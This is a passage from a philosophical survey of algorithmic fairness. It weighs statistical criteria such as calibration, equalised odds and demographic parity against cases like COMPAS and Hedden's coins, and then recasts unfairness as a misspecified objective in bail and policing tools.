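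Long overstates one step when he writes that, if a tool is calibrated and everyone faces the same cut-off, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. A small change to Hedden's rooms gives a counterexample. If the coins labelled 0.125 in room A were labelled 0.25 instead, A's base rate would be 55%, above B's 50%, but its false positive rate would be 33%, below B's 40%. The false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the base rate. This doesn't undermine Long's main argument, which requires only that a single standard applied to everyone can produce unequal error rates.

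Equalising error rates may also help nobody. Fleisher, drawing on Long, describes a version of COMPAS that gives white defendants higher scores until their false positive rate matches that of Black defendants. More white defendants would go to jail unnecessarily, and no Black defendant would be better off. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue more generally that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. A defender of equal error rates could insist on closing the gap only by making fewer mistakes about Black defendants, for instance with better data. That would be an improvement, but much of its appeal is that fewer people would be wrongly jailed, which would be good even if the rates remained unequal.

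### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that Hedden's case covers only an unusual kind of prediction. Researchers can find a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but they can't repeatedly release the same defendant, so the developers of COMPAS had to use the records of thousands of other defendants. A criterion might be necessary for predictions based on other people's histories even if it is unnecessary for predictions based on a person's own.

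Viganò and colleagues think the difference matters morally. They imagine an insurer that could set a driver's premium using either the driver's own record or accidents among people of similar age and gender. The second method makes the driver pay for what other people did, which seems to breach a duty, recognised by many philosophers, to treat people as individuals. Stronger reasons can override this duty. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use statistics about a patient's group if this makes saving the patient more likely. But a prediction from other people's data would always need some justification. Viganò and colleagues suggest that good overall results may not be enough, and that the harm from mistakes may also have to be proportionate between groups, which equalised odds might be the way to ensure.

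Fleisher replies with a case in which a factory makes coins in batches, and all the coins in a batch have the same bias. Even if the labels, and so the predictions, are based on tosses of other coins in the batch, the case seems as fair as before. Hedden's version without coins supports the same reply, since tools that predict reoffending are already trained on other people's records.

Viganò and colleagues could answer that coins from one batch are interchangeable and people are not. Even so, it is unclear how equalised odds would help. An insurer that charges a driver for strangers' accidents does not treat her more as an individual by making mistakes about men and women equally often. Viganò and colleagues introduce the requirement of proportionate harm "for the sake of the argument" and do not claim that experts know which criterion would satisfy it. They show that equalised odds could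 still be necessary for tools like COMPAS, but give little reason to think that it is.

### Does fairness require calibration?

The coin case does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but showing that fairness requires it takes a separate argument. Hedden argues that if the same score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, people with that score seem to be treated differently because of their group.

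In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that fairness requires calibration in one example but not in another. They equate unfairness with a kind of discrimination in which someone treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group, through a type of act that tends to leave that group worse off.

In the first example, a film service gives each user a score for how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who does not, and skipping it is worth 0. If p is the true probability that a user will like the film, watching is worth 2p − 1 on average, so users should watch when p is above 0.5. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a user who follows accurate scores gains an average of 0.25 per film. If the service gives accurate scores to women and inaccurate ones to men, men will generally choose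 worse films and gain less.

Equal error rates would not solve this. Suppose the service wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and women, but the men have about a 10% chance of liking theirs and the women about 40%. Each mistake then causes an average loss of 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman.

In the second example, a judge decides which prisoners to release on parole. The risk scores are calibrated, but the judge uses different cut-offs for men and women to equalise the error rates. As a result, the labels "high risk" and "low risk" are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person who stays in prison but would not have reoffended. Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, because equal false positive rates make the average harm equal for men and women.

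That average covers only prisoners who would not reoffend. Suppose that 50% of the men and 32% of the women would reoffend, and that both false positive rates are 20%. The judge would wrongly keep 10% of all the men and 13.6% of all the women in prison, so whether the two groups suffer equally depends on which average matters. The example also does not refute Hedden's position, because the underlying scores are calibrated and he allows different cut-offs when someone acts on them.

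A hiring example poses a more serious problem for calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a job market in which past sexist discrimination has left men more likely than women to be qualified for certain jobs. An employer judges every application by the same standard. Since an application is imperfect evidence, a man with a given mark is more likely to be qualified than a woman with the same mark, so the marks are not calibrated. To calibrate them, the employer would have to give a woman a lower mark than a man for an identical application. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that fairness gives the employer no reason to do this, and most people would probably call it discrimination.

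This puts three claims in conflict: uncalibrated scores are not unfair in hiring, they are unfair in sentencing, and hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that our views about algorithms should match our views about ordinary hiring. He is less sure which claim to reject, but suggests that fairness may permit uncalibrated scores in some cases where base rates differ.

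Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which the coins have no labels but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each in room B a 0.3 chance. Scores can be calibrated only if they are based on the room. If fairness requires calibration and also forbids using group membership, no predictor can be fair. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and drop the ban. That seems harmless when the groups are rooms, but it is much harder to accept when they are men and women applying for the same job.

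A defender of calibration could reply that the employer's marks are grades for applications, not probabilities. The same reply works against one of Fleisher's examples, in which a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a contaminated house could poison children, and treatment is cheap, so the city's tool gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 corresponds to a higher probability of lead for Black homeowners than for white homeowners, yet nobody has grounds for complaint, and the score is an instruction to treat the house. Both examples are compatible with a narrower requirement that scores should be calibrated when people will use them as probabilities.

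### One person, many groups

Even the narrower requirement depends on the idea that a calibrated score means the same for everyone. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration cannot ensure this, because every person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people from eight groups. The table shows how likely people in each group are to have the outcome.

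| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8. Her chance of having the outcome is 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. This is the *reference class problem*, in which a person's probability depends on the group we compare them with, and there may be no clear way to choose that group.

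Adding more groups cannot remove the problem completely. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because any other predictor gets some people wrong, and those people form a group too.

A defender of calibration might say that it guarantees accuracy for groups, so that women's scores as a whole are as accurate as men's. Hu finds this "cold comfort" to someone whose own score is misleading. Hedden is concerned with individuals who suffer unfairness because of their group. But a model that combines many features does not usually classify someone as a woman first and then score her accordingly. Hu argues that a statistical gap alone cannot show that her sex is the reason for her score. Other criteria that compare groups have the same problem. Hu suggests that philosophers may have overlooked it because the people in their examples often have only one or two features,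 such as which room they are in.

Hu's argument weakens the case for calibration but does not prove that fairness can do without it. Calibration may be worth requiring even if it does not guarantee that every score is accurate. If a tool overstated the risk of Black defendants as a group, judges who took its scores at face value would tend to treat them too harshly. Calibration by race would prevent that, even if the scores were still misleading about women. Hu leaves room for other defences of calibration, but anyone who defends calibration by race has to explain why race is worth checking, and that explanation will come from history and morality, not from the definition of calibration.

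In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) agree that data cannot settle the probability for one person, but they argue that the problem becomes smaller when a model makes predictions about many people. Their solution builds on *multicalibration*, a method that computer scientists introduced in 2018. It starts with a large collection of groups that can overlap, such as women, 20-year-olds, 20-year-old white women, and people the model scores at 0.2. A model is multicalibrated if, in every group, its average prediction is within a small margin of the share of people who have the outcome.

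Any model can reach this standard with enough data. A program looks for a group whose average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than a set margin, corrects the predictions for that group, and repeats the search. Each correction lowers the model's mean squared error by at least a minimum amount that depends on the margin and the size of the smallest group. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process must end.

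The same idea can resolve disagreements between two models. Suppose their predictions differ by more than five percentage points for many people. The program splits these people into those for whom the first model's prediction is higher and those for whom it is lower, then takes the larger group. Within that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than five points, so at least one average must be more than 2.5 points from the actual rate. If the averages were 30% and 50% and the actual rate were 42%, for example, both models would need correction. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 records would bring two reasonably accurate models to within five points of each other for 95% of people.

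The choice between two equally good models can be arbitrary, which matters for fairness. A hospital might use a model to decide which patients get home visits from a nurse, and another model equally supported by the data might select different patients. With enough data, the hospital can correct the models until they rarely disagree.

The benefit to Emily is more limited. If the collection included all eight of Hu's groups, the corrected model would give white women of 20 with her old score an average probability of about 70%. Another fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change the figure again, and adding more facts would eventually make the groups too small to measure. Two models that agree about her may both be wrong, and she may be among the 5% of people about whom they still disagree. Multicalibration does reduce the need to decide in advance which groups deserve protection,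 since the collection can include a great many. But even if a court's predictions were well calibrated for every group, it could still be wrong to jail people on the basis of those predictions.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher proposes treating all the criteria as evidence. Violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness and meeting it evidence of fairness, but other facts may outweigh the evidence or explain it away. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's prints can be on a stolen weapon. Similarly, unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness even though the coin predictor has them and is fair.

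How strongly a violation of a statistical criterion suggests unfairness depends on whether we would expect a fair tool to violate it in the same situation. Suppose a credit score helps people judge whether they can afford a loan, and repayment rates differ between groups. A fair score should be calibrated, because users in every group need equally good information, so a lack of calibration would be a reason to investigate. But we should expect even a fair score to have different false positive rates across groups, so such a difference is no evidence against the score.

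Fleisher thinks COMPAS's unequal false positive rates matter more than its calibrated scores, because people wrongly flagged may go to jail unnecessarily. But the reasoning about the credit score seems to apply here too. Rearrest rates in Broward County differed by race, so a well-calibrated tool would probably have had unequal false positive rates even if nothing was wrong with it. Fleisher's better argument is that the rearrest rates themselves probably reflect unequal economic opportunities, biased policing or both, and that a tool that carries these inequalities into bail decisions can add to the injustice. On this argument, the error rates are evidence about the police, the courts and the wider society at least as much as about the algorithm, as a defender of the institutional thesis would expect.

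Treating the criteria as evidence also explains why forcing a tool to meet one can be pointless. Raising white defendants' scores until the false positive rates match would remove a sign of unfairness without removing its cause. Fleisher calls this "news management". Forcing a tool to be calibrated can improve it if poor training data made its scores misleading for one group, but would be a mistake if a college had designed the scores to make up for past discrimination.

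The test cases leave little support for the strong statistical thesis that fairness consists entirely in meeting some statistical criterion. The weaker claim that every fair algorithm must meet a certain criterion is plausible only for calibration, and only for scores that people use as probabilities. Even then, calibration is required because people rely on the scores, and someone still has to choose which groups to check. A criterion may also be necessary for one particular use, as calibration is for the film service. Defending such a claim requires a moral argument about who could be harmed and why the criterion protects them.

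## The moral views behind each criterion

An argument for a particular criterion usually depends on factual beliefs as well as values. Suppose Maria, Tom and Ruth are choosing a bail tool for a county whose records show more rearrests among Black defendants than white defendants. Maria believes the records are accurate, so she expects a good tool to flag a larger share of Black defendants. Tom believes that both groups reoffend equally often and that the police arrest Black people more for the same conduct, so he regards a gap in flagging rates as a sign of error. Ruth agrees with Maria about the records, but she thinks that unjust poverty caused the difference and that defendants should not be penalized for it. Tom and Ruth may both ask for demographic parity (equal flagging rates), Tom because of a factual belief and Ruth because of a moral one.

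### Two assumptions about data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disputes about criteria to unstated assumptions about data. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would like to know about from the records that stand in for them. A college may care about applicants' perseverance, but it can record only their answers to a questionnaire. Since nobody can observe that perseverance directly, anyone who calls the college's decisions fair has to assume something about it.

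One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that applicants' records closely match their real qualities. A college that believes this can meet the requirement of individual fairness, to treat similar applicants similarly, by giving similar decisions to people with similar records. Even then, a yes-or-no decision will admit some applicants just above the cut-off and reject nearly identical ones just below it.

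The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that every group has about the same distribution of the real quality, so any large difference between groups in the records comes from how people made them. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students. A college that assumes equality should admit similar shares of each group, because decisions based on raw scores would reproduce the distortion.

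Both assumptions can be false at once. If 50% of group A and 40% of group B would do well at college, but biased tests give estimates of 50% and 20%, relying on the tests would be unfair to B. Friedler and colleagues argue that equal admission rates in such cases would also discriminate, against the better-prepared group.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the two assumptions to the criteria in the COMPAS dispute. They say a tool *amplifies disparity* if the groups differ more in their flagging rates than in the real quality. Demographic parity always prevents this, and a perfect tool would satisfy it if the groups really are equal. If the records are accurate, equalised odds also prevents amplification, and a perfect tool would satisfy it too. A tool can satisfy predictive parity and still amplify disparity, because it can flag almost everyone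 in one group and almost nobody in the other.

Yeom and Tschantz propose a test for cases where only part of the recorded gap in base rates between groups is real. The gap in flagging rates may be no larger than α times the recorded gap, where α is the share of the recorded gap that is real. In the two-group example used to explain the impossibility theorems, the recorded base rates differed by 18 points. Flagging rates differed by 10.8 points for the tool with equal error rates and by 30 points for the calibrated tool. If the records are accurate, the limit is 18 points, and only the calibrated tool amplifies disparity. If only half the recorded gap is real, the limit falls to nine points, and both tools amplify disparity.

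The value of α is a question of fact, but objecting to amplification is a moral judgment that is open to doubt. Hedden's coin predictor flagged 60% of the people in room A and 50% in room B, even though the rooms had equal base rates. It amplified disparity without treating anyone unfairly. Yeom and Tschantz regard amplification as a reason to investigate a tool, not as a full definition of discrimination.

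### Biased records and unequal lives

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, groups may differ, but decision-makers should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools. They use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But evidence that the groups differ would refute Tom's reading but not Ruth's.

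In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish two kinds of bias by adding an earlier stage, the potential people are born with. People's lives turn this potential into actual abilities, which records then measure. *Measurement bias* distorts the records, while what the paper calls *life's bias* makes the abilities themselves unequal.

They illustrate this with an example from Reuben Binns, in which women have worse loan repayment records than men. Lenders may let men pay late without recording it, which would be measurement bias. Or more women than men may be single parents and find it harder to repay, which would be life's bias. A bank could check its files for unequal leniency, but it could not learn from any file whether the burden on single mothers is unjust, or whether a lender should make up for it.

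Theories of justice disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class does not shape them and institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. Others think it is never unjust for parents to read their children bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to differences in measured ability.

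Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to reject the rule that demographic parity is right exactly when groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or injustice has separated them. In one, discrimination keeps the mothers in one group poor, so more of them live near factories whose pollution causes a severe disorder in their children. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but leaves the child with monthly migraines. A perfectly accurate test would select more pregnancies in the polluted area for treatment. Equalising the treatment rates would benefit nobody, because it would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy child migraines.

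In the other counterexample, rescue drones sent out during a flood save more lives per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city, so sending the drones where they save the most people gives its members perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances even if no injustice influenced where people live, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. This case is less decisive, since someone who thinks rescuers should save as many people as possible will reject it. The medical case is enough to refute the rule, because equal rates there would only do harm. Choosing a criterion therefore requires knowing how the decision affects people as well as how the difference arose.

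### Equal evidence and equal care

Defenders of calibration, such as Hedden, treat a score as evidence that should mean the same thing whoever it describes. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. The objection is strong for bail, because a judge can hold the same belief about two defendants and still treat one of them worse. It is weaker when people use their own scores, as borrowers do when they check whether they can afford a loan.

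Benjamin Eva also judges scores by how well they reflect the world, but he does so for whole groups. His criterion, *base rate tracking*, requires each group's average score to mirror its base rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The coin predictor satisfies base rate tracking, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. But a tool that satisfies it would still do so if its scores were shuffled at random among the members of each group, because the averages would not change. A judge could then learn nothing from the scores about which members were risky. The intuition also has exceptions. Many people think it is fair for airports to screen every passenger's bags because the screening ignores differences in risk between passengers.

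Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a court jails many harmless Black defendants for each dangerous one it releases, but does the opposite for white defendants, it may care less about the liberty of Black people. In ProPublica's data, there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants. Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group, and that unequal ratios are initial evidence that they don't.

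A court can care equally about both groups and still produce unequal error ratios. Suppose it thinks that jailing a harmless person is c times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. For a defendant with risk p, jailing has an expected harm of c(1 − p) and releasing has an expected harm of p, so the court should jail the defendant only if p is above c/(1 + c). If c is 4, the cut-off is 0.8. A court that gives both groups' errors the same weight will use the same cut-off for both, but the ratio of errors also depends on how risk is distributed in each group. In the two-group example, a single cut-off produced 100 errors of each kind in A, but 40 false positives and 160 false negatives in B. For this kind of reason, Hellman says that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. She adds that more accurate tools would reduce the problem, and that designers avoid improving them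 because they wrongly assume the law always forbids the use of race.

Equal concern can require different cut-offs for different groups. If detention does twice as much harm to people in a poorer group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their homes, c rises from 4 to 8 for them and the cut-off rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Long accepts this implication. Someone who wants courts to care equally about everyone therefore has to find out how much detention harms different people, and that information isn't in a table of predictions and outcomes.

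### Past injustice

Lazar and Stone (2023) include a group's history in their criterion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. In their view, people who use such a model reinforce the earlier injustice. By this criterion, the people in Hedden's room B have no complaint about their higher error rate, because nobody has oppressed them and no better predictor exists.

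Under this view, COMPAS is less clearly unfair than ProPublica concluded. The tool's overall error rate was 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants, a much smaller gap than the one in false positive rates. Critics would have to argue that wrongly flagging people as high risk matters more than other mistakes, or that biased arrest records hide some of the errors. Whether a developer could improve the tool for Black defendants is largely a factual question, but deciding how much accuracy for white defendants it would be reasonable to give up requires a moral judgment.

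The encyclopedia attributes a related complaint to Grant (2023), who calls it "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts rearrest and default, so a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show it. This can happen even when a score is calibrated, as with the bank that scored applicants by postcode alone.

### Equality of opportunity

Another approach starts from the idea that people's prospects should depend only on things for which they are accountable. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, take what a person gets from a decision and subtract what that person deserves. They then require the result to have the same distribution in every group among equally deserving people. Different assumptions about what people deserve and get lead to different criteria:

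| Criterion | What a person deserves | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The prediction |
| Equalised odds | Whatever matches the actual outcome | The prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The size of the error |
| Predictive parity | Whatever matches the prediction | The actual outcome |

A bank might lend to everyone it expects to repay. If people who would repay deserve a loan, those who get one have a difference of 0 between what they receive and what they deserve, and those the bank refuses have a difference of −1. For these differences to have the same distribution in each group, the bank must refuse the same share of good borrowers in each. The same reasoning applies to people who would default, whose difference is 0 if the bank refuses them and +1 if they get a loan. Together, the two requirements are equalised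 odds.

The table also shows a weakness in equal accuracy. This criterion counts errors the same way whether they help or harm a person, so it doesn't distinguish an employee whom an algorithm overpays from one whom it underpays.

Heidari and colleagues interpret the impossibility theorems as conflicts between moral assumptions. Equalised odds holds people accountable for what they actually do, and predictive parity for their predicted risk. They argue that at most one of these kinds of accountability is acceptable in most settings, so there is usually no moral reason to want both criteria. Their example of accountability for risk is drink-driving law, which punishes drunk drivers alike although few of them cause an accident.

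This interpretation helps Northpointe less than it seems to, because Heidari and colleagues must also assume that people benefit from the outcome and not from the prediction to derive predictive parity. That assumption fits their example of students who use a forecast to decide when to take an exam, since failing sets them back a year and the forecast itself does them no harm. It does not fit bail, because the prediction itself can lead to someone being jailed.

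The derivation also uses an idea from the economist John Roemer, who compares people by their rank within their own group. If Alice has more education than most women and Ben more than most men, they may count as equally deserving even though Ben has studied for longer. Heidari and colleagues treat everyone with the same prediction as having the same rank. But if a tool flags the riskiest 50% of one group and the riskiest 20% of another, two people who are each riskier than 70% of their own group have the same rank but get different predictions.

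Heidari and colleagues are also being generous when they call equalised odds "Rawlsian". *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that Rawls was concerned with people's opportunities from childhood onward, while computer scientists have turned his principle into a rule for judging candidates in a competition. For example, a bank that rejects few good borrowers, and equally few in every group, does not help people whose schooling left them unable to repay.

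### From one principle to several criteria

In the COMPAS dispute, the principle of treating like cases alike supports equalised odds if defendants with the same outcome count as alike, and predictive parity if defendants with the same score do. People also disagree about which differences are relevant. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income. The income difference seems relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars think race consists partly of such disadvantages. On that view, comparing only people with equal incomes removes part of the racial difference the comparison was meant to examine.

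More specific ideals have the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) considers the ideal that group membership should be irrelevant to a decision. A statistician might express this by requiring decisions to be statistically independent of group membership, which is demographic parity. Someone thinking causally might require only that membership have no effect on the decision. Hedden's predictor fails the statistical requirement because it flags different shares of the two rooms, but it meets the causal one because the rooms don't influence the coins.

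A single criterion can also fail to distinguish cases that differ morally. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that in American universities, the gap between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and Black students both violate demographic parity. Discrimination helps explain why Black students are under-represented, whereas East Asian students are well represented despite discrimination. A university that looked only at the gaps would have the same reason to change its admissions in both cases.

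Closing a gap without regard to its cause can harm the people it is meant to help. Lipton and two co-authors studied a method for admitting men and women to a computer science graduate programme at equal rates without using their gender. The method favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. It therefore penalised women who applied in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning, where the programme most needed them.

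Some injustices involve no comparison between people. A judge who refuses parole to everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, but wrongs each prisoner who deserved release. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that designers should start from an actual injustice, find out what maintains it and ask who is responsible for changing it. They accept that criteria can help detect problems. Their approach bases the choice of remedy on far more evidence than a table of errors, but it still requires a view about which differences are unjust.

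### Individual shares and group averages

Most theories of distributive justice are about what each individual should receive, not about group averages. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) argues that group criteria therefore shouldn't be treated as mathematical versions of those theories. Suppose justice requires that everyone have at least five units of a medicine. In one group of 100, 95 people have 5.1 units and five have none. In another group of 100, five people have 50 units and 95 have 4.9. The averages are 4.8 and 7.2, so a comparison of averages would rank the second group higher, even though 95 of its members have too little and only five in the first group do.

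Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, find a similar gap between statistical criteria and people's welfare. They show that equal error rates correspond to a welfare-based idea called envy freeness, and predictive parity to one called prejudice freeness, but both correspondences hold only under certain conditions.

Hertweck and colleagues give group criteria a more modest role. A decision-maker first chooses an ideal distribution among individuals and measures how far the actual one departs from it. Because no real system is perfect, the decision-maker then checks whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. In the medicine example, this means comparing the share of each group that has too little, which is 5% in one group and 95% in the other.

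Both steps are necessary. If every student deserves a B, and a teacher gives a C to every member of a small minority and a B to everyone else, the grades are close to the ideal overall, but one group bears all the errors. If a bank decides loans by tossing a coin, no group suffers more than another, but many people who would repay are refused.

This proposal explains why someone could care about equalised odds without believing that it defines justice. It does not imply that unequal errors are unjust in themselves, and Hertweck and colleagues describe them only as signs of possible injustice. People can also disagree about what pattern to look for. Some researchers would require only that every group reach a minimum standard, to avoid equality that makes one group worse off without helping any other.

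### What better data would settle

Good evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest could resolve the disagreement between Maria and Tom. If it showed that Black and white defendants reoffend equally often, Maria would have to give up her reason for expecting unequal flagging rates. Data could also show whether lenders record late payments differently for men and women, whether a tool could be more accurate for a disadvantaged group, and how much a week in jail harms different defendants. Some factual disputes will last longer, because nobody can measure the potential people were born with, and even good crime records depend on what victims report and officials write down.

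Ruth already accepts Maria's figures, so more accurate records would not bring them closer to agreement. Evidence about the causes of the difference might, if Maria has never considered that poverty produced it. But if they agree about the causes and Maria still thinks that public safety justifies acting on the current risk, they disagree about who should bear the burden of an injustice that neither the defendants nor the court created. Two judges can likewise accept the same forecasts but disagree about how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent one crime.

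## The argument that unfairness is a misspecified objective

Anyone who designs a bail tool takes a side in disputes like the one between Maria and Ruth, often without noticing. The designers have to decide what the tool predicts, how bad each kind of mistake is and which comparisons between groups matter. According to the misspecification thesis, unfairness arises when they get these decisions wrong, or when the tool learns something other than what they decided.

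Gabriel and Ghazavi apply the idea beyond COMPAS, to language software that associated certain jobs with one gender and to face-analysis software that worked less well for women and people who are not white. They describe such systems as out of line with important values such as fairness, or with society's wishes. These are different standards, because a society can want something unfair.

Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, treat fairness as one of several values that a system should respect, along with privacy and safety. This makes conflicts between values easier to see. A developer who wants a model to work well for a small minority may need more data about its members, and collecting that data puts their privacy at greater risk, which error rates don't measure.

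### Objectives, information and principals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares an AI system to an agent who acts on someone else's behalf, as a manager acts for a company's owners. Economists call the person who delegates the task the principal. LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise along three axes. The system's objective may differ from what the principal wants. The principal may lack the information to predict or check what the system does. And there may be several principals who want different things. LaCroix divides them into "shareholders", meaning everyone who builds, runs, uses or profits from a system, and "stakeholders", the people it affects.

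Predictive policing has problems on all three axes. The police want less crime, but the software forecasts where crime will occur, and it learns from arrests, which depend heavily on where officers have patrolled. More patrols produce more arrests, which make the same streets look dangerous the next year. The residents of those streets know the least about how the software works and have the least power to correct it.

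Solving the problem on one axis may not solve it on the others. If the police had a perfect record of every crime and published their code, residents could still object that they had asked for street lighting and youth clubs instead of patrols. LaCroix contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was easier to align because its task is easy to define and directly affects few people. A bail tool also has a narrow task, but people disagree about whether it is the right one.

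### What an incomplete objective costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies mathematically what happens when an objective leaves out something that people care about. In the paper's model, a person wants more of every attribute of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving the world by that measure.

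If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could reduce one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to increase something in the objective, so the state would not be final.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, for every level of overall value, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that gains in other attributes cannot make up for extreme losses in one. Second, a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes overall value below any given level.

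Only part of this applies to bail. If a court's objective counted the crimes it prevents and ignored liberty, the best policy would be to detain everyone, as the first theorem implies. The harm would be enormous, but limited by the number of defendants in the county. The theorems also assume that the missing attribute competes with those in the objective, and fairness does not always compete with accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies that a more accurate score often leaves less total unfairness to distribute. So leaving fairness out of an objective is dangerous mainly when unfairness helps achieve that objective.

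Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can gain from the machine by regularly revising the objective based on the results. A court could do something similar by reviewing whom its tool had led it to detain, but it would have to measure the effects on defendants as well as the arrests.

### The label, the costs and the constraint

Designers can misspecify three parts of a bail tool: the label it predicts, the weight it gives each type of error, and any constraint meant to make it fair.

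Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups will reoffend, but that the police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% of those in group B. Arrest records would then show reoffending rates of 30% in A and 20% in B. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy calibration, predictive parity and equalised odds on these records, but it would miss 25% of the reoffenders in A and 50% of those in B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this problem *label bias* and argues that popular fairness criteria generally cannot fix it. Demographic parity would reveal the gap in this example because it does not use the label, but it would also flag a gap that reflected a real difference in reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. Some developers predict arrests for violent crime instead, since researchers believe these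 records are less distorted. A similar fault affected a health-care algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need.

The costs of errors determine the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a court that wants to maximise

E[d(p − c)],

where d is 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 if it releases them, p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and E is the average over all defendants. The cost of detaining one person is c, on a scale where preventing one violent crime is worth 1. A detained defendant adds p − c to the total and a released one adds nothing, so the court should detain people whose risk is above c. The formula does not mention groups, so everyone faces the same cut-off.

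A court that has never discussed c still acts as if it had chosen a value for c. If it detains everyone with a risk above 20%, it treats preventing one violent crime as worth five detentions. If c leaves out the jobs and homes that people lose while in jail, the court will detain too many people, no matter how accurate its forecasts are or how evenly it applies them. The formula also counts every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues say both assumptions can be relaxed. They call the quantity "immediate utility" because it ignores long-term effects.

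Now suppose that group A has the higher false positive rate under this rule, and that the court must make the rates equal. Mathematicians handle such a constraint by putting a price on violating it. The court charges itself a price λ for each false positive in A and credits itself λ for each one in B. A detained defendant with risk p has a 1 − p chance of being a false positive, so detaining that person now adds

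p − c − λ(1 − p) in group A, and p − c + λ(1 − p) in group B.

Setting each expression to zero gives a cut-off of (c + λ)/(1 + λ) in A and (c − λ)/(1 − λ) in B. Demographic parity works the same way, except that λ applies to every detention, not only to false positives. The table shows the results when c is 0.5 and λ is 0.2. For simplicity, the groups are the same size and have the same number of people without the outcome; otherwise λ would differ between them.

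| Requirement | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Demographic parity | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Under equal false positive rates, the court would release someone in A with a 55% risk and detain someone in B with a 40% risk. Only one value of λ makes the rates equal, and it depends on c and on how risk is distributed in each group.

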